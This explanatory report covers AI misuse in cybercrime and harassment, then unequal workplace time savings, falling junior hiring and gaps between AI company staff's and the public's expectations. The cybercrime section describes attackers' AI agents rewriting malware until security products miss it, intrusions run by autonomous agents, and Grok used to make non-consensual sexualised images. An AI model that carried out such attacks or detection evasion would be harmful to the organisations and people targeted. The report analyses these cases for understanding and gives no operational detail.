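Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can observe some criminal activity that doesn't appear on forums, because offenders use their products or attack their customers. Their reports have become more alarming. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive at research, deception and writing malware. By May, Google was describing AI use on an "industrial scale", and in November it reported that attackers were increasingly using teams of autonomous agents.

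ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that threat actors' operations have benefited too. This doesn't contradict the forum studies, because using AI "in some capacity" includes both correcting a single email with a chatbot and handing an intrusion to agents, which is a far more intensive use.

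The companies count different things, and none of them observes a representative sample of offenders.

| Source | What the company examined | What it would miss | What AI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Its most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026 | Typical misuse, and anything it did not detect | Mostly let fewer people carry out familiar crimes faster |
| Anthropic, banned accounts | 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse from March 2025 to March 2026 | Offenders who avoided detection or used other companies' models | Helped at every stage of familiar kinds of attack |
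| OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) | More than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024 | Undetected networks, and activity on other services | Made existing operations more efficient |
| Google, May 2026 | Break-ins it investigated, misuse of its Gemini models and its own research | Attacks that victims did not notice or took to another firm | Mostly sped up familiar attacks |

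Percentages from such data describe offenders who were caught. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 banned accounts, or about 560, used AI to build attack tools such as malicious software. If Anthropic's detectors recognise malicious code more easily than a fraudulent letter, the true share among all offenders is lower. The number of bans is also a poor measure of growth, because a company that hires more investigators will probably ban more accounts even if misuse stays the same.

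The strongest candidate for a new capability is a case in Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. It was the first case Google identified in which it believed AI had helped develop an attacker's method of exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the method widely, and Google may have prevented this by finding it first. Even so, attackers have been breaking into computers through unknown flaws for decades.

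Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small trials as a major trend. Google, for example, announced its November findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes its AI security products. This incentive is a reason to be cautious about words such as "industrial", but it doesn't make the individual cases false.

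### State groups, organised fraudsters and beginners

State-backed groups were among the most intensive users of AI. Anthropic reports that a group it links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents kept checking whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrote the malware if so. Previously, defenders could slow such a group for a while each time they learned to recognise its tools.

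States also use AI for persuasion. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the company banned two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China.

Methods can spread quickly from states to other attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state campaign that ran largely on autonomous agents. By August 2026, it had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. That nine-month gap is much shorter than the delays on Dread. But both dates are when Anthropic detected the activity, and criminals may have started earlier.

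Organised fraudsters have used AI in more ordinary ways. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. These groups already had staff, targets and ways to receive money, so they could adopt a chatbot much as a legitimate call centre would. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) again found that offenders typically combined AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. AI translation may still change who the victims are, because networks no longer need staff who are fluent in a language to defraud people who speak it.

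The evidence conflicts most over how much AI helps people with little skill. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers, and CyberScoop summarised its report as showing that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found that beginners mostly failed.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating lone offenders as unskilled. One person in Anthropic's report ran an automated operation across ten rented servers to search 1.8 million phone apps for passwords and other credentials. That person was careless about hiding but hardly a beginner, and used AI in place of the colleagues such an operation would once have needed. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, which excludes people who tried and failed, while successful offenders have little reason to describe their methods on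 an open forum.

Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts that orchestration, the ability to coordinate AI systems through a whole operation, now separates high-risk from low-risk offenders more than technical skill does. Hughes and colleagues similarly found that managing automation at scale is a skill in its own right. The early adopters who matter most are therefore probably people who already know how to run a criminal operation. The number of high-risk offenders could grow as agents need less direction, so beginners' failures with 2025 tools are weak evidence about later years.

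### Hours for attackers, weeks for defenders

AI has shortened some attacks to less than a working day. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberInsider reports that another attacker, whom Google investigated, took less than six hours to build and launch a large campaign to steal passwords and other credentials.

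In one case from the same group, criminals stole a company's key to a paid AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Apparently nobody cancelled the key in that time. One case can't show how long defenders typically take to respond, and Anthropic's report doesn't compare response times between large and small organisations.

A simple calculation shows what faster attacks do to organisations that install security updates slowly. Suppose that organisations install an update at random times over the 30 days after its release, and that attackers learn to exploit the flaw it fixes after a days. Averaged over all the organisations, the time each spends exposed to a known attack is

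(30 − a)² / 60 days

If attackers need ten days, the faster group of defenders is exposed for an average of 6.7 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, that average rises to 14 days, although the defenders are no slower than before. For organisations that take up to 90 days, the same change raises the average from 36 days to 44. The increase is about the same for both groups, but the slower group was already exposed for more than a month.

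Many small organisations may have survived such long exposure because attackers lacked the time to study them. A skilled criminal had little reason to spend a week learning a clinic's unusual, outdated system. Anthropic warns that AI now makes obscure systems easy to understand, so this protection is disappearing. If so, small firms, hospitals and public bodies could face a sharp rise in attacks without having changed anything. This is an inference from how the attacks work, since none of these reports breaks down attacks by victim size.

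Hospitals and public bodies may also have good reasons to delay updates, which can interrupt equipment that must keep running or require a supplier's approval. Early access to restricted cyber models can help defenders find flaws sooner, but a clinic benefits only when someone installs the fix.

AI defences spread at their own pace. Most small American firms report no use of AI, so few can have chosen it for security. But default rollouts, such as a better fraud filter in an email service, also protect people who would never have bought them.

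Individuals can also use chatbots to defend themselves. OpenAI found that people used its models to detect scams three times as often as to create them, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Defence may still not be winning, because one scam script can reach thousands of people while each check protects a single person. Most older Americans don't use chatbots, so they don't get this protection.

### Sexualised image editing with Grok

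The offenders described so far had to seek out AI and learn to misuse it. In early 2026, an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, removed most of that work for people making sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. The images they made with its image generator led to calls to ban X itself.

People were already selling fake nude images before the update. Hughes and colleagues found a forum advertisement from spring 2023 that offered them for $1 each, or $75 for 90. A buyer had to find the seller, pay and wait. The researchers take this trade as a sign that safeguards on mainstream products were working, since few people would pay for something a popular chatbot did on request. They suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well safeguards hold.

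Grok put the ability inside a product that people already used. X also contained photographs of possible victims and an audience for the results, so someone could act on an impulse that would never have led them to a crime forum. The number of potential offenders then depended on how many people had access to Grok on X, and no longer on how many had the skill or determination to find a specialist.

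Even a tiny rate of misuse matters when a product has millions of users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialist service has 5,000 customers who each buy 20 images a month, or 100,000 in total. A mass product with 100 million users would produce 500,000 if one user in 200 made a single abusive image each month. A survey of typical users would show little cause for concern, because the other 99.5% would have done nothing wrong.

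Hughes and colleagues use the episode to show how easy access changes the scale of harm, but they do not estimate how many images people made. They also point to other causes. X's owners had promoted the generator as having very few restrictions on sexual content, and the researchers argue that influential communities on the platform encouraged misogyny. The same tool might have led to less abuse on a service with different rules and users.

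The update also reached everyone at once, including people who would otherwise have been late adopters or would never have offended. Defenders therefore had no period between the early offenders and the later ones when they might have noticed the problem. The women and others in the images had made no choice about AI.

Hughes and colleagues consider this kind of harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. They recommend strengthening safeguards and regulating the business models that reward companies for releasing such tools with little testing. A platform can withdraw a feature from all its users as quickly as it introduced it, but specialists who have built their own tools can keep using them.

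## Who gains time and money, and who loses work

At work, AI often benefits some people and harms others. Workers who use it can save time, but someone who has never used a chatbot can miss out on a job because an employer uses one.

### A few workers save most of the hours

In the summer of 2026, Northeastern University surveyed 38,375 American adults, of whom 20,275 had jobs. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and Time at Work* that 55% of workers use AI less than once a month or never. A third of workers use it at least once a month and say it saves them an hour a week or more. Only 9% say it saves them eight hours or more, but they account for over half of all the hours saved.

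| Group of workers | Share who say AI saves them at least an hour a week |
|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 59% |
| High school graduates | 20% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 54% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 19% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 25% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 39% |
| Aged 45 to 64 | 28% |
| Men | 38% |
| Women | 27% |
| Information and technology | 74% |
| Hospitality and service | 20% |

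Savings also rise steeply with seniority. Much of the gap in savings between education levels comes from whether people use AI at all. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74% use it monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. Among users, about 80% of those with a graduate degree and 67% of high school graduates save at least an hour.

Workers estimated these time savings themselves. They had to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and may have forgotten the time they spent correcting its mistakes. A few people who exaggerated could also make the savings look more concentrated than they are. The survey used an online panel rather than a random sample, and weighting the answers by age, education and similar traits can't fully correct for differences between people who join such panels and people who don't.

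The time savings are even more unequal when measured in money instead of hours. When Lazer and colleagues valued each hour by household income, the 10% of workers with the most valuable savings accounted for 68% of the total value. But household income can include a partner's earnings, and workers are not necessarily paid for the time they save.

Employers may take much of the time that AI saves. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other job tasks, according to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). In the Northeastern survey, 66% of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI also said their employer now expected more work, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people used it. Some workers respond by hiding how much time they save. An executive interviewed by Anthropic found that staff did this because they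 hoped to spend ten free hours a week walking their dogs, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026).

### Selection on gains

People who expect to benefit most from a technology have the strongest reason to adopt it first. Economists call this selection on gains. Because of it, early results can be a poor guide to what later adopters will gain, even if every early user reports truthfully.

Suppose AI would save 100 of a firm's 1,000 employees eight hours a week, another 300 three hours, and the remaining 600 half an hour, and that the three groups adopt it in that order.

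| New adopters | Hours each saves a week | Average among all adopters so far | Total hours saved a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8.0 | 800 |
| 300 | 3 | 4.25 | 1,700 |
| 600 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2,000 |

After the second group adopts, the average user saves 4.25 hours a week. A manager who expected the same saving from each of the other 600 employees would predict 2,550 more hours a week, but the firm would gain only 300. The fall in the average is a composition effect, since AI works as well as before for each person. Some of the last group may have been right not to adopt AI, since learning to use it could take them more time than it saved.

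The same problem affects projections from the Northeastern figures. If high school graduates used AI as often as people with graduate degrees, and two thirds of users still saved an hour, the share of high school graduates saving an hour would rise from 20% to about 49%. If the people who gain most from AI tend to adopt it first, the true figure would be lower, because the new users would be people who had so far seen little reason to use it. The published results don't show how much lower, since they don't compare users by when they started.

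Among AI users, 83% of those with formal training from their employer save at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without it. Training may help, but employers may also train the people whose jobs suit AI best. If so, giving everyone the same training could raise the share who save that much time by less than 16 percentage points.

### When beginners gain most but adopt late

In other cases, the people who benefit less from AI may get it first. Suppose AI would save 100 experienced employees one hour a week each and 100 beginners four hours each, but the experienced employees get access first. The average saving would be one hour a week per person in early results and 2.5 hours after everyone had adopted AI.

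Chatbots may help people with less expertise the most. Humlum and Vestergaard cite two controlled studies as evidence. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer support agents who received an AI assistant, and Noy and Zhang gave professionals writing tasks with or without ChatGPT. A likely reason is that the chatbot supplies knowledge that experienced workers already have.

This finding and the Northeastern survey, in which senior and highly educated workers save the most time, can both be true because experiments and surveys measure different things. In an experiment, people get the same task and the tool to do it with, so the results show how much AI helps a beginner who has both. A survey measures the hours people actually save, which also depend on how much of their job AI can do and whether their employer lets them use it. A beginner could gain the most on each task and still save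 few hours a week.

It is less clear whether beginners adopt later. Americans under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, but workers aged 18 to 24 are less likely than those aged 25 to 44 to say AI saves them time at work. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), 60% of early-career workers who named a beneficiary of AI's productivity gains said they benefited personally, compared with 80% of senior professionals. This difference in benefits could arise even if both groups started using AI at the same time.

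Danish records suggest that chatbots may also help less experienced people move into new occupations. Since chatbots arrived, workers who use them have been more likely than others to switch occupations, especially into IT support and clerical jobs that don't require formal qualifications. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few switched to raise the average for all chatbot users, and people who change jobs may be more ambitious or better connected than those who don't. Still, if chatbots helped them switch, measuring only the hours saved in a worker's current job would leave out an important benefit.

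### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known evidence that people are losing work to AI comes from ADP, an American payroll company. In the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, divide them into five groups, and compare employment across the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

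Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, total employment grew by about 4%.

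The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and their rate of leaving fell at least as much as it did among young workers in the least exposed occupations. However, hiring has slowed across the United States in general, and this hurts people entering the labour market most, whether or not AI is the cause.

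Education accounts for a large part of the gap. In the firms that the researchers could follow back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to nine points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19 points down to slightly above zero. A weak job market for graduates could have produced some of the original gap. But AI can do much of what people learn at college, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect.

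Employment in more and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The researchers respond that employment in the more exposed occupations had returned to roughly its earlier level relative to the less exposed ones by November 2022, and has since fallen below it. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for higher interest rates.

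The most direct evidence linking AI to falling employment among young workers comes from data on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where AI was taking over tasks. Where it mainly assisted people, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. A general slump in graduate hiring wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

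Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured a causal effect. The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and their sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The payroll records also don't show which firms or workers used AI. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores predict actual use rather poorly, so some of the "exposed" employers may barely have adopted it.

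### Adopters and non-adopters in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's national statistics office to measure adoption directly, surveying workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey. The researchers linked those answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations through December 2024.

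They then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another. If chatbot users' and non-users' earnings both rose by 4% over two years, the estimated effect would be zero, even if users had earned more all along. The method assumes that the two groups' earnings would have grown at the same rate without chatbots.

The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the results ruled out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the same research under an earlier title, reports in an abstract that this was also true for early adopters and intensive users. So after two years, these groups had gained no measurable pay advantage, even when they reported large productivity gains.

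Humlum and Vestergaard also found the American pattern in Denmark, where early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost early-career workers at about the same rates as workplaces that didn't, so the adopting firms were not driving the decline.

### Why the two studies differ

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, while Humlum and Vestergaard compare adopters with non-adopters within exposed occupations. The two methods could give different results even in the same country.

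Suppose AI led every employer of accountants to hire 10% fewer beginners. Some would do so because chatbots already handled part of the work, and others because they expected to buy AI soon or had lost customers to a competitor that used it. Adopters and non-adopters would cut hiring equally, so the Danish method would show no effect. If employers instead cut hiring because they had taken on too many graduates during the pandemic, the comparison of occupations could make AI look responsible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that anticipation, competition, poor measurement of adoption, and firms' choice of whether to adopt all cause problems for comparisons between firms.

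The dates also matter, because the Danish records stop 18 months before the American ones, and companies have since gained access to agents that can take on whole tasks. A Danish workplace that encouraged staff to use a chatbot in 2024 may have had little in common with an American one that ran agents in 2026. But later adoption can't explain why early-career employment had already fallen at Danish firms that were not encouraging chatbot use.

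The Danish findings therefore weaken the claim that firms' own use of AI was reducing junior employment by the end of 2024. They provide much less evidence about 2026, or about harm that spreads from adopters to the rest of an occupation.

### Graduates in 2026

Evidence on American graduates in 2026 is mixed too. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a monthly government survey to check unemployment in June, July and August. The rate for recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young workers without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

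*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by five percentage points among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

Both results could be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so a drop in earnings need not raise unemployment. Averages over all graduates also dilute losses in particular subjects. If the most exposed subjects produced a fifth of graduates, a fall of five percentage points in those graduates' employment rate would lower the overall rate by one point, which a general survey could easily miss.

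### People who were never hired

Employers described the same slowdown when Anthropic interviewed 58 companies in 2026. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of them said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions in hiring came at companies that expected to grow without adding staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from leaving jobs unfilled after people resigned.

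One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it began using an agent to check documents against its approval rules. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves.

When companies use AI instead of hiring, none of their employees lose a job, and the people they would have hired don't know they missed one, because the job may never be advertised and rejected applicants can't tell whether AI was the reason. Layoff figures don't include these losses. A count of vacancies could in theory reflect them, but vacancies also fall for many other reasons.

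Reduced hiring also takes years to have its full effect on employment. Suppose a profession has 100,000 junior workers, a quarter of whom are promoted or leave each year, and employers normally hire 25,000 replacements. If employers cut hiring by 40%, to 15,000 a year, and keep it there, the number of junior workers changes as follows.

| Years after the cut | Junior workers | Fall from the original number |
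|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 82,500 | 18% |
| 3 | 76,900 | 23% |
| Eventually | 60,000 | 40% |

Nobody is dismissed, and hiring stays at its new level, but the shortfall keeps growing. Part of the widening gap in the American payroll data could therefore be the delayed result of an earlier fall in hiring, so the widening doesn't prove that AI's influence on hiring is getting stronger each year.

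Employers that stop hiring junior analysts may later have few experienced people to promote. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing database queries. According to Huxiu, some law firms now have junior and senior lawyers review AI's drafts together so that the juniors still develop judgement.

Anthropic's interviews can't show how common any of this is. Anthropic chose the companies for variety, according to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), and all of them were its customers. Companies that pay for Claude have presumably found more uses for AI than most. Managers may also find it easier to tell an interviewer about jobs they never created than about people they dismissed.

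### Why the employer's adoption can matter more than the worker's

Learning to use AI gives workers limited protection when other people's use of it eliminates jobs. Executives might cancel an analyst job because they use AI themselves, even if every applicant is an expert user. Knowing how to use AI could still help workers compete for the jobs that remain.

Contractors have even less say in the decision. Huxiu reports that nine of the 58 companies had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, and Faisal adds that offshore contractors were affected first. A customer service agent abroad could therefore lose work because an American client adopted AI, even in a country where few people use it. That country's figures for AI use would not reveal the risk, and the loss would not appear in American employment statistics.

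Employers also influence how much their staff use AI. At Danish workplaces that neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers in the exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers did all three, the figures were 93% and 28%. Some of this difference probably arises because employers that expect large benefits from chatbots have more reason to invest in them.

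The Danish study found no loss of junior jobs at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, whereas most of the companies Anthropic interviewed said AI was reducing their hiring. Wilmers and colleagues also found a shift away from junior technical hires inside Anthropic. The Anthropic findings are more recent and involve heavier AI use, which may explain the contrast. Other possible explanations are the way researchers chose the companies and managers' readiness to attribute to AI cuts they would have made anyway. A study linking firms' use of agents to hiring records from 2026 could help settle this.

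### Who expects to lose work

Anthropic's survey of about 81,000 Claude users gives some evidence of who expects to lose work. People answered open-ended questions, and Claude inferred from their answers their occupations, how much AI sped up their work, and whether they thought AI was already replacing them or soon would. A fifth of respondents said they worried about losing work to AI. Those in the quarter of occupations where people use Claude for the most tasks mentioned a threat to their own job three times as often as those in the quarter where people use it for the fewest.

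Worry about being replaced was high among people whom AI slowed down, lower among those who saw little change, and then rose steadily with the size of the speed-up. The people who gained the most time were therefore among the most worried. An accountant who finishes a two-hour task in 15 minutes may reasonably wonder whether the firm will need as many accountants.

These respondents chose to answer, and all used personal Claude accounts, so they may have been unusually enthusiastic and more likely than people using an employer's account to keep the benefits for themselves. Claude may also have misread some answers. Worry doesn't measure risk, since people may be repeating news they have read.

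The Northeastern survey, which includes non-users, suggests that concern is also common among those who gain little. Among workers aged 18 to 24, 27% expected AI to have only a negative effect on their job over the next five years, compared with about 15% of those aged 25 to 64. The share was 22% among people with limited experience who usually follow instructions and 9% among those who set their organisation's strategy. The payroll evidence provides some support for the greater pessimism of the youngest and least senior workers.

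AI slowed down some artists and writers who found it too rigid for their own work. They still feared that its spread through creative fields would make work harder to find, because clients satisfied with AI's output may stop commissioning them.

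## How AI companies and governments misjudge ordinary use

AI companies decide what to release, and governments decide what to regulate, partly by guessing how people will use AI. The people guessing are rarely typical users, since a developer may work with AI all day and a legislator may hardly ever open a chatbot. They can misjudge ordinary use by assuming that other people use AI as they do, treating a company's customers as representative of the public, or hearing mainly from early users who are organised enough to make their case.

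### Anthropic's staff and American adults

For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults largely the same questions. The averages in the last row of the table come from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
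| A task that suits AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |

The row on time saved describes what people experience now, while the other rows concern what AI will be able to do, which may differ from what people will use it for. Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the study, told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it.

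A large time saving on tasks suited to AI can be a modest saving on a whole job. Someone who has ten hours of these tasks a week and uses AI to finish them in a quarter of the time saves seven and a half hours, or 19% of a 40-hour week.

The two surveys differed in ways that affect the comparison. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed the adults through an opt-in online panel, while Anthropic polled its own staff, who stand to gain if AI succeeds. The adults could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. If the share of "don't know" answers was also in that range for the question about a Nobel-level discovery, only 31% to 34% of all the adults asked expected one. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, so fewer than four in ten took part, and the most enthusiastic may have been the most likely to answer.

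These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 52 percentage points, but the public's answers do change. Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults about a month later, in September, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

A similar divide exists beyond Anthropic. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center discussed surveys of American adults and AI experts in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. The interview's summary calls the gap between the wary public and the optimistic experts "night and day".

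### A shared view of unemployment

The staff and the public differ much less in how they connect AI with unemployment. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports nearly identical slopes for this relationship in the two groups.

People who reason the same way can still reach different forecasts. Suppose everyone expects unemployment of 5%, plus one percentage point for every ten points of their own work that AI could do. A member of the public who says AI could do 28% of their work would then expect unemployment of 7.8%, while an employee who says 75% would expect 12.5%. DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026) reports actual forecasts of about 8% and over 12%. DoNews labels the item as machine-written, so it is weak evidence for the exact figures.

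Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups probably disagree because they have had different experiences of what AI can do, not because they hold different theories of the labour market. If so, evidence about how well AI performs particular jobs should narrow the disagreement more than arguments about labour economics would. But the pattern could also reflect temperament, since a person who is gloomy about AI may give high answers to both questions.

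Staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can do today but disagreed about how fast it will improve and how much time it saves. Sacher and colleagues entered each person's answers into an economic model to estimate growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2030. The median result was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, a rate that would double the economy in about four and a half years. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference.

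The model calculated those growth rates, so the people in the study may not expect them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 paper, reports very different results from a comparison of growth forecasts by five groups, including employees of AI companies and the general public. The median in every group was 2.5% a year, somewhat above standard forecasts of 1.7% to 2.0%. People may not work out what their beliefs about tasks imply for the whole economy, or they may allow for obstacles that Anthropic's model understates. Either way, insiders and the public seem to differ far more in their answers about tasks than in their growth forecasts.

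### Generalising from one's own work

Staff and the public both seem to judge how much AI can do in other people's jobs by how much it can do in their own. This may be a mistake, because one person's job is a poor guide to another's. As an invented example, suppose AI could do 75% of the work in jobs that make up a tenth of employment, and 20% of the work in all other jobs. The average would be 25.5%. If everyone assumed that other people's work was like theirs, people in the first group would guess nearly three times the average, and everyone else would guess about a fifth below it.

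Anthropic's employees are at particular risk of this error because they work in a company whose agents put in more hours than its people do. Other firms face obstacles that a young company built around AI largely avoids. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the study, described some of them at Harvard in September 2026, as reported by 赵 in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. He said that the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles every four to seven months, but that large companies may gain little until they reorganise their data, which often sits behind internal barriers, and give the models enough background information. The 1,334 employees surveyed may give these obstacles less weight than he does. Sacher and colleagues stress that the staff's answers are not Anthropic's plans or official forecasts, so the survey doesn't show that the company acts on them.

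Light users can make the opposite mistake and underestimate AI. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe twice a month is unlikely to see an agent finish a long task, and may judge AI by an outdated version. An official like this might put off preparing for a risk that is already close. However, the similar answers about today's AI suggest that the public doesn't badly underrate its present abilities. If light users underestimate anything, it is more likely to be how fast AI is improving or how much time it can save. They could also be right about their own jobs, since an answer of 28% may be accurate for a nurse and too low for a programmer.

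### Customers as a sample of the public

A company that distrusts its staff's impressions can study its customers instead. Anthropic's Economic Index Survey, whose first results appeared in June 2026, linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of their sessions. Anthropic invited users at random, but people chose whether to respond, and the analysis excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June.

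Roughly 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. Managers made up 23% of respondents, compared with 7% of US workers. Drivers, builders and kitchen workers were underrepresented, and only 12% of respondents were women. The respondents came from many countries, so the US workforce is only a rough benchmark.

Surveying too many computing workers can distort even a simple average. Suppose 60% of computing workers and 20% of everyone else think that AI could do most of their tasks. If 30% of a survey's respondents work in computing, its overall figure would be 32%. If computing workers made up their true share of 4%, the figure would be about 22%. The survey's figure would therefore be too high by almost half, even if everyone answered truthfully.

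Anthropic could correct for occupation by giving each programmer's answer less weight and each driver's more. This wouldn't make the drivers who responded typical of drivers in general, because a driver who opened Claude five times in a few weeks probably differs from one who has never tried it. The correction would also depend heavily on the few respondents in underrepresented occupations.

Usage logs can also mislead analysts who infer people's jobs from their requests. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, so such an analyst would conclude that managers hardly used Claude. Anthropic suggests that managers use it for other kinds of work.

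A bigger sample doesn't help if it draws the same kind of people. When Anthropic put a short quiz version of its expectations survey online in September, 23,075 people from 146 countries completed it within 48 hours, nearly twice as many as the employees and American adults combined. But all of them had found an AI company's page of economic scenarios in its first two days.

Customer data may become more representative as adoption spreads. According to Anthropic, Claude's early users were highly technical, and its newest users bring it tasks from lower-paid work. This change in who uses Claude will itself shift the company's average results, even if each group uses it the same way as before.

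### Heavier users worry less

Anthropic's *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (2026) covers both users and non-users of AI. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through its online panel in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. Cognitive dependency, in which people come to rely on AI so much that they can no longer think for themselves, was second, at 56%.

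Fears of job loss and dependency were both weaker among heavier users. Of people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Dependency worried 46% of daily users at work and 62% of people who never used AI there. A company that judged the public's fears by those of its daily users would have underestimated each by ten percentage points.

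Using AI may reassure people by teaching them to work with it or showing them its limits. Worried people may also avoid AI, as British women with strong concerns seemed to do. Education probably doesn't explain the gap between users and non-users in fear of job loss. People with postgraduate degrees worried more about losing jobs than people with no more than a high school education, by nearly ten points, and other surveys show that educated people use AI more at work. The gap might therefore be wider among people with the same education.

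People who worry less about depending on AI aren't necessarily at lower risk. Anthropic also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Across the whole sample, these shares imply that roughly 11% of Americans were worried and expected significant disruption, while 15% expected it but weren't worried. So more than half of the people who relied on AI most were unconcerned about relying on it. Some may simply have had a useful tool they would miss, as a driver would miss a car. But others may be losing skills, as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have.

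The Economic Index Survey can also miss a loss of skills. The people who most often handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and other aspects of work. They reported learning as much as other users did, but Anthropic warns that these are self-assessments and that people can lose skills without noticing.

Those users were aware of the danger of job loss. Only 10% of all respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. Experienced users may recognize a risk but expect it to affect someone else.

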